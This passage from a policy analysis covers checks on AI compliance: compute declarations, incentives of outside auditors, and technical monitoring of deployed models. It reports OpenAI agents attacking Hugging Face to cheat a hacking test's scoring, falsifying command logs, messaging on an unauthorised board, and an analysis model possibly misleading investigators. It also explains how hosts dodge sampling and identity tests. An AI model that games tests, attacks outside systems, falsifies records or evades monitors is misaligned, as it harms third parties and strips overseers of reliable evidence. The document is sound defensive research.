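Developers can also build a model out of existing ones. When a developer merges several models into one set of parameters, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute used to make them, counting any shared starting model once. The Commission's guidelines also include the compute of the merged models. When the existing models instead become separate components of a larger one, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a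 developer could use this rule to hide compute. For a model assembled from ten components that each took 10^25 FLOP, their rule gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines seem to give 10^26, because they count the compute behind any existing parameters built into a new model.

Under the Commission's rough test, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In experiments that Spelda and Stritecky cite, fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. Training a model of this size on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, one fifty-millionth of the threshold. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still act against a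 company that did this, but a compute declaration would not alert it.

Finally, a model can use extra compute when it answers, for instance by reasoning at length or producing many solutions and picking the best. A model trained below the threshold may then perform like a larger one. Erben and colleagues exclude this compute from a threshold for developers because it is used after the developer has supplied the model. That is defensible as accounting, but the declared figure can stay the same while the model's practical ability rises.

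### Checking a declaration

A regulator can begin checking declared compute without anyone's cooperation by comparing it with the model's benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Regulators could do this now, but distillation or better data can also make an honest developer's model look suspicious, so an unusually high score justifies little more than asking the developer about it.

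Purchase and cloud records provide stronger evidence. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. One invoice for 16,000 chips would disprove the claim of 4,000. Erben and colleagues think this check is technically feasible, mostly with data that cloud companies already collect. The obstacles are legal. It is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to those data, and about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also split its training among several cloud companies, or belong to the same company as its cloud provider.

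For developers that own their chips, regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run on such a cluster would pass the European threshold in three days and California's in about a month. A run on the 16,000 chips in the example would pass the European threshold in 18 days, but the order would not have covered a cluster of that size.

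Electricity use can show whether chips were busy. If each chip and its cooling drew 1 kilowatt, 16,000 chips would use about 25 gigawatt-hours in 65 days, while 4,000 chips would use about 6 gigawatt-hours. Providers of general-purpose models generally have to document their energy use, so some of the data should exist. However, Bertuzzi's February report says that the Commission had also given a lower priority to its method for estimating that use. The main weakness of using electricity data is that a developer can attribute the extra electricity to other work, such as answering customers' requests.

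Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power readings alone could reliably identify training that an operator wanted to hide. They were considering governments that deceive each other, so some of their doubts may be too strong for a company facing its own regulator. They also note that inspectors could immediately start visiting sites to count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. But access is hard to get, and a camera can't show what a chip is computing.

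A regulator could also check a chip's location remotely. The chip would answer signals from servers in known places, using a secret key to prove its identity, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would help the regulator find chips that a developer hadn't declared. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the method probably needed better chip security first, since anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

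More intrusive checks examine the training itself. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model's parameters so that they can resume training after a failure. A verifier could load one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data and see whether the result matches the next snapshot. With 1,000 snapshots, repeating 20 stretches would take about 2 per cent of the original compute. But if the developer had hidden extra training between two snapshots, 20 randomly chosen stretches would include that gap only about 2 per cent of the time. The verifier would also have to look for unusually large changes in the parameters between snapshots.

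Even a perfect match would confirm only the training that the developer declared. The verifier would still have to account for enough of the remaining chip time to rule out another large run. It would also need the developer's data and code, which are valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order".

The most ambitious proposals build the check into the hardware. A secure processor beside each AI chip could save parts of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. A casing around the hardware would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready in under two years and then added to existing chips. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for a comprehensive system was still unavailable, and that introducing it would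 require a worldwide effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

A simpler device would limit how much data can leave a group of, say, 128 chips. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections for a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, while a million tokens of text take up a few megabytes. The chips could therefore answer users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, so a regulator could largely leave them out of the count. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models across distant chips with less communication, which makes the limit less effective.

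### Compute and safeguards

A correct compute figure does not show whether a safeguard works. Two services built on the same model have the same declared training compute even if one runs a weapons filter on every request and the other has no filter, because the filter is separate software. Finding out whether the filter runs requires checking the service itself. Refusal training adds to the figure, but it adds the same amount whether or not the model learns to refuse dangerous requests.

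This creates a small perverse incentive, since a developer just under a threshold could cross it by doing more safety training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends accounting standards that don't discourage developers from reducing risk. Leaving safety training out of the count would remove this incentive, but Erben and colleagues advise against it because such training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. An exemption would also give developers a reason to label ordinary training as safety training, so the regulator would have another declaration to check.

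## What makes outside auditors report accurately

A regulator that can't check a declaration itself can require the company to hire an outside auditor. But the company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose that client and deter others. The AI companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors are free to pick lenient ones.

The best evidence on how to weaken this conflict of interest comes from factories in India.

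### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required many of the most polluting plants in the state of Gujarat to submit an audit every year. An audit firm visited each plant three times, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants hired the auditors and shopped around on price. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, because plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

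Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported.
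- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated measurements at some of these plants too. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants met the legal limit, with 73 per cent at between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The colleges found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19 per cent were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

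Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The new rules therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, and did not merely attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

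The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 per cent. Accurate audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear the regulator. An accurate audit of an AI developer will likewise achieve little if nobody acts on a bad result.

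Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when payments for accuracy began, which is weaker evidence that the payments helped. But they began at the same time at every plant under the new rules, so some other change at that time could have caused the increase.

The researchers also argue that the rules depended on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a higher fee and do no more work. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And a randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still have to skip measurements. A lawmaker who copies only the cheapest rule shouldn't expect the same results. Even all the rules together might work less well over a longer period, for instance if the colleges began colluding with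 the auditors.

### How a weak seal attracts the wrong companies

Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but when certification is voluntary, lax checks also affect which companies apply. One example is TRUSTe, which websites paid for a privacy seal. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest.

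The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each online form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed programs on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

Certified sites can end up less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Suppose a seal costs $1,000 a year and the certifier approves everyone. A famous shop would gain only $500 from the seal, because customers already trust it, so it doesn't apply. An honest newcomer would gain $2,000 and a dubious site $5,000, so both buy it. Dubious sites then make up a larger share of the certified group than of the web as a whole.

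If the certifier rejects nine in ten dubious applicants, a dubious site's expected gain from applying falls to $500. The site then stays away if it has to pay the fee even when it fails, but if only successful applicants pay, it loses nothing by applying. Edelman (2006) noted that certifiers who earn a fee for each seal and nothing for a rejection have little reason to be strict. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman 2009) reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not found that any of them required a member to change anything.

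TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's findings, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both could be true even if certified sites were worse than uncertified ones. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending users hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe may therefore have applied its rules correctly to some of these sites, but customers who took the seal as a sign of good conduct would still have been misinformed. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

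A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed to be a modestly useful sign of trustworthiness. This suggests that a seal's strictness determines who applies for it. If the assessors under California's voluntary SB 813 scheme are lenient, the developers that would fail a strict assessment may be the most eager to apply.

### What auditors of AI companies need to see

An honest auditor can still miss an idle safeguard if the company doesn't provide the right evidence. Different kinds of access let an auditor check different declarations.

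| Access | What an auditor can check | What an auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | Whether one service refuses particular requests on the day of the test | Other services, later changes, and whether the model or a filter produced the refusal |
| Internal documents | Whether a procedure exists, and which tests the company recorded | Whether staff followed the procedure, and any records the company left out |
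| Model weights | How the model behaves without filters, and whether a little retraining undoes its refusals | Whether separate filters are running, and on which services |
| Staff and logs | Whether a filter ran, on what share of requests, and how staff responded to alerts | Missing or altered logs, and how much harm the filter prevented |

Access to more sensitive material isn't always more useful to an auditor. In the hypothetical case of the weapons filter, the filter ran on less than a tenth of the traffic. An auditor could study the model's weights for months without discovering this. If the logs record when the filter runs, a random sample of 1,000 requests would show it running on only about 95.

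Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose grading audits so that the public knows how much confidence each one deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the organisation.

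Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A regulator that gave a credit for a level 1 audit would still rely largely on the company's word.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Several of them work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research that assess AI companies, so their employers could benefit if more companies needed audits.

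A useful audit requires more than access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same group warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's narrow law on hiring tools as an example.

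### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the work in detail, so outsiders can judge how independent the investigation was.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

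They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test that included impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough of the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant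 activity on the board. Other auditors could use this method wherever a company keeps two sets of records that should match.

Even a complete set of records can be wrong. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a command, apparently in small experiments with fooling the scorer. An auditor who uses logs to check a safeguard therefore has to consider whether the AI system could have altered them, as well as whether the company did.

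OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, mostly about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI limited the period covered to 26 June through 13 July. The questions didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

These limits excluded some of the evidence most relevant to a compliance credit. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. The public learned about the alert from OpenAI's own report, because the outside investigators had no mandate to assess the safeguards. They did have deep access to evidence of the agents' conduct, so a single assurance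 level would describe such an inquiry poorly.

### Free computing and future invitations

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) pointed out this support and noted that the model doing the analysis came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

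The credits probably didn't work as a bribe. The investigators used them to read OpenAI's data, so they were more like borrowed equipment than income. METR disclosed them, and three people could not have read that much material in six days without AI. The inquiry also reported some embarrassing findings, but this is only modest evidence of independence, because OpenAI had already disclosed the secret message board at a conference three weeks earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

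The credits may have done more harm to the quality of the analysis. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators on purpose. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

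OpenAI's control over publication and future access is a more serious problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and METR says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its main conclusions.

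When *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that such a report shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite METR next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved insufficient. OpenAI was more open than it had to be, but an inquiry that depends on the company's goodwill can't reassure people who doubt that goodwill.

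Redwood may be freer to criticise AI developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood said that losing its official relationships with them would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's survival.

Formal independence rules can miss these pressures. Bak-Coleman (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026) criticises the guidelines of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI. He says the guidelines' employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the guidelines cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. He also objects that the forum's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His tone is polemical, but an evaluator who hopes to work for the company next year clearly has a conflict of interest, even if the company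 pays nothing for the evaluation.

Assigning auditors at random would reduce their dependence on a company for future access more directly than banning fees would, because the company could no longer drop an auditor who had criticised it. Developers could pay into a common pool, and a public body could assign the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, and that body could run the pool.

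Repeat checks would suit some AI declarations better than others. Two teams that sample the same logs should agree on how often a filter ran, so a large difference would indicate a mistake or dishonesty. But two honest teams could disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If their pay depended on agreement, they might give the answer they expected from the other team.

The threat of a repeat check is also weaker for an auditor with few clients. If a second team rechecks each report with a 20 per cent probability, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8^10), compared with 20 per cent for an auditor who files only one. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator would need to repeat a much larger share of the audits than Gujarat did. It could probably afford to, because the total number of audits would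 be small.

### Scarce auditors, leaks and paper audits

Finding enough auditors is the first practical difficulty. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the existing work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills, quality and access to information among the market's problems.

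Strict independence rules could worsen the shortage of auditors, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, but they also want the number of auditors to grow quickly, and these aims conflict, at least at first. One compromise would be to let people with recent industry ties do technical work but not decide the findings. Some of the work also requires less specialised knowledge. For example, counting how often a filter ran takes access to logs and basic statistics, and software may be able to do part of it.

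Companies also worry about leaks. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any filters, and internal documents can reveal training methods or security flaws. But most checks don't require the weights to leave the company's premises. Auditors can work on site, as METR did, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team.

The need for secrecy can justify shortening the public report, but not letting the company decide what a regulator sees. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish at most 30. A regulator with the full version could judge whether such cuts protected trade secrets or spared the company embarrassment.

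Finally, an audit can itself earn a company credit for care it hasn't taken. If a law presumes that a company took reasonable care because it passed an audit, the company benefits most from the cheapest auditor who will pass it, much as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. Compulsory audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, stop a careless developer from avoiding audits but not from choosing a lenient auditor.

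Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants who audit public companies. The register of auditors under California's AB 1405 would give such a body some of the information it needs, but the body would also have to check audits itself. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it did little to check their work.

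## Technical checks on deployed AI systems

An accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring between audits. Outsiders can do some of this monitoring by using the service, but the rest requires the company to produce evidence that it can't easily fake.

### Unannounced sampling

The simplest check is to send requests without warning and see how the service handles them. If a safeguard is missing on a share r of requests and an inspector checks n requests at random, the chance of finding at least one unprotected request is:

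chance of detection = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If a safeguard is missing on 1 per cent of requests, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one request without it. This holds whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. Detecting a gap of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 samples. Large gaps take far fewer. In the invented case, the weapons filter ran on only 9.5 per cent of traffic, so checking two random requests would reveal the gap 99 per cent of the time.

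The formula holds only if the inspector can tell whether the filter handled a request. An outside inspector can tell only when the filter should block the request, which is rare in ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 would trigger the weapons filter, there is a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 300 ordinary requests would contain none that do, and the service would then look the same with the filter off. The inspector therefore has to write requests that should trigger the filter but otherwise look like those of real users.

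The model may refuse a dangerous request by itself, which hides the fact that the filter is missing. If it refuses half of the unfiltered test requests, the inspector needs about 600 samples instead of 300. A weak filter also lets some dangerous requests through while it is running, so one harmful answer doesn't prove that the filter was off. The inspector has to compare the share of test requests blocked with the share the company declared.

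Samples have to resemble ordinary traffic because a company can treat known tests differently. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that recognises questions from public benchmarks, sends them to the advertised model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. An inspector could ask that provider 3,000 benchmark questions and find nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore need newly worded questions, and they need ordinary accounts because the provider could also recognise an inspector's account or network address. The model may also recognise a test without the company's help.

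Testing a safety filter on one interface doesn't show whether it works on another. Suppose the filter is missing only on an API that carries 1 per cent of the traffic. Three hundred suitable requests sampled at random from all traffic would probably reveal the gap, but 300 sent through the consumer app never would. Outsiders can't randomly sample other people's requests, so they have to test each interface separately, and each host if the model is open-weight. Testing ten hosts this way takes 3,000 requests, which is still cheap because a short request usually costs a fraction of a cent.

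### Comparing a served model with a reference copy

Many companies host open-weight models that another developer released. A host can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits, or by quietly answering some requests with a smaller model. Either change could affect how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical test for such changes. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. If both sets of answers came from the same model, tokens should match about as often between the sets as within them. The program can shuffle the answers between the sets many times,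 recalculating the difference in match rates each time, to estimate the probability that identical models would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

With 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning it caught altered models about three times in four. The alterations included quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test could also detect further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This could help expose a host that had retrained a model and weakened its refusals.

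In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (a particular model on a particular host) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of these differed more than the answers of a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that no host saw the results before publication.

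A host can avoid detection by switching models for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that when a host used a quantised model for 20 per cent of requests, the test did no better than chance. They also trained classifiers to recognise quantised models from their output, but these were correct about half the time, no better than guessing.

Later tests are better at detecting partial substitution. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a service for random digits or strings, because each model's attempts at randomness have a distinctive pattern. When a host replaced 30 per cent of the answers, their method detected it 85 per cent of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of honest cases. This excludes pairs of models too similar for the method to separate. The method could also estimate the replaced share to within 4 percentage points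 if the substitute was a known model. However, requests for random digits are unusual, so a dishonest host might learn to recognise them.

The method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in number formats and low-level software. A regulator that treated every difference as deception would accuse many honest hosts. If the regulator widens the test's tolerance to avoid this, the test may stop catching anything. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two older tests, including the one from 2024, to allow for honest differences in settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a host that replaced 10 per cent of its answers.

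API-TAIL's own test measures how unlikely a trusted copy of the advertised model would be to produce each answer. An honest host's settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the test first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that still score as very unlikely. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip. The table shows how often the test detected hosts that advertised Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, but replaced some answers with another model's. The requests used hosts' default settings, as an ordinary user's would.

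| Substitute model | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own service | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The bottom row matters for safety credits because a host that kept using an old release for a quarter of its requests would usually pass, even if the developer had improved the model's refusals in a new release.

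Passing is weak evidence for other reasons too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the 2024 test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify faithful service. Because these tests compare models, they also reveal little about a separate filter unless the prompts trigger it.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare with the deployed service. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders typically see only a fixed user interface and have no control over the model's settings or logs. A regulator could instead keep answers from the official evaluation and later check whether the service still produces similar ones. Gao and colleagues propose such comparisons for detecting changes over time. The regulator could use them to decide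 when a credit needs review, but not to determine whether a change made the product less safe.

### Signed logs and hardware attestation

A company's own logs can cover every request, unlike an outside sample. Each entry could record the model version, whether the filter ran and its result. The company adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature no longer matches if anyone alters the entry. Each entry can also include a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. If the company regularly deposits the latest hash with a regulator, it can't rewrite or delete older entries without detection.

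This costs very little, but the company can still sign a false entry or leave a request out. Inspectors can catch omissions by sending their own requests and later looking for them in the log. By the same sampling formula, if the company omits 1 per cent of requests at random, 300 test requests will probably reveal it. False entries are harder to catch because the company controls the software that writes them.

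Hardware attestation is a way to check whether a deployed AI system is running its published code. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the rest of the computer can't alter. When the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of its code and signs a statement containing that hash with a key built into the system. Anyone who has the published code can calculate its hash and compare it with the signed one.

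In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used hardware with an isolated area to show that a filter had run. They put the filter in that area, together with a program that every request and response had to pass through. For each response, the hardware signed a statement that combined the hash of this software with a hash of the request and the response. When they altered the filter's code, the signed statement or the response, verification detected the change every time.

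Responses took 25 to 38 per cent longer, and producing the signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but only rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour. The signature didn't cover the main model because it ran elsewhere, through an ordinary API. Cai and colleagues measured the effect of running a whole model in protected hardware, using a small Llama model on one chip. Output fell by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 per cent with one.

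Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in the experiment, and 41 per cent of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. Every response still received a valid signature, because attestation proves only that the filter ran. Jin and colleagues say that developers shouldn't advertise attestation as proof of safety. They also point out that a dishonest developer could study the public filter and design an agent to get past it.

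Attestation can cover more than a single filter. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that signs a statement about each step of an AI agent's work, including calls to the model and decisions to stop. One signature ties the agent's permissions to the user's original request and the applicable regulations, so the operator can't substitute looser permissions later. Scher and Thiergart suggest using protected hardware to show that the model a company deploys is the one evaluators tested. Comparing hashes would have shown that the Llama 4 model Meta entered on LMArena differed from the one it released.

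These checks all require trusting the chipmaker or cloud company that controls the signing keys. Scher and Thiergart think existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. A developer that owns its servers also has physical access to the chips, which gives it more opportunities to tamper with them.

A signature also covers only the response it comes with. A developer could attest every response in its consumer app and none in its API, so a regulator would have to require attestation on both and treat any unsigned response as unprotected.

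### Rerunning past requests

A verifier can also check past answers by regenerating them. The company saves each request, the answer, the settings and the random numbers that the model used to choose its words. The verifier picks some requests at random, runs them on the declared model and compares the results. Rerunning one request in 1,000 adds roughly 0.1 per cent to computing costs. For a million requests, those 1,000 checks would almost certainly find a model substitution that affected 1 per cent of requests, provided the comparison could detect it.

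The comparison is difficult because the same model doesn't always give the same answer. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the models, with each model set to choose the most likely token every time. The outputs never matched exactly. Chips and software can add numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences. If one changes a word, the rest of the answer can change too.

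Verifiers can check whether a company is running the model it declared by approximately comparing the model's internal calculations. The company saves a compact fingerprint of those calculations with each answer, and the verifier checks whether a rerun produces a similar one. According to a summary by the research programme MATS, a method called Activation-DiFR almost perfectly separated a model quantised to 4 bits from the original after two tokens of output. This is far more sensitive than comparing finished text, but the verifier needs the company's cooperation and a copy of the model.

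The company must commit to its records before it learns which requests the verifier will choose, or it could prepare good records for only those requests. It commits by handing over a hash of the full record. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to the record of a model's calculations took 5.8 milliseconds. The verifier then checks a randomly chosen path through the calculations, which takes about 12 milliseconds and 3.4 megabytes of data. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also starts with a commitment to the record, but then uses cryptographic proofs of randomly chosen layers of the model. This method has worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run.

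Checking a few layers may miss a small change. If a company falsifies one layer out of 80 and the verifier checks eight, the verifier has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If the company does this on 30 requests, the chance of finding at least one falsified layer rises to 96 per cent. Replacing the whole model is riskier for the company, because it changes every layer.

A verifier can also rerun a filter. If the declared filter blocks a saved request that the service answered, the filter was probably off or had different settings at the time. Most ordinary requests wouldn't trigger the filter, but filters are usually smaller than the main model, so the verifier can rerun them on far more requests.

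The main objection to rerunning is privacy. The company has to keep users' conversations, which it may have promised to delete, and let someone else process them. The verifier also needs the model's weights. Both problems are smaller if the verifier works on the company's premises or inside protected hardware, though using protected hardware again requires trusting the hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

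A zero-knowledge proof lets an AI company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used, mainly the model's weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a procedure in which the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. An auditor sends a request and receives an answer and a proof. The auditor's software then checks the proof against the request, the answer and the commitment.

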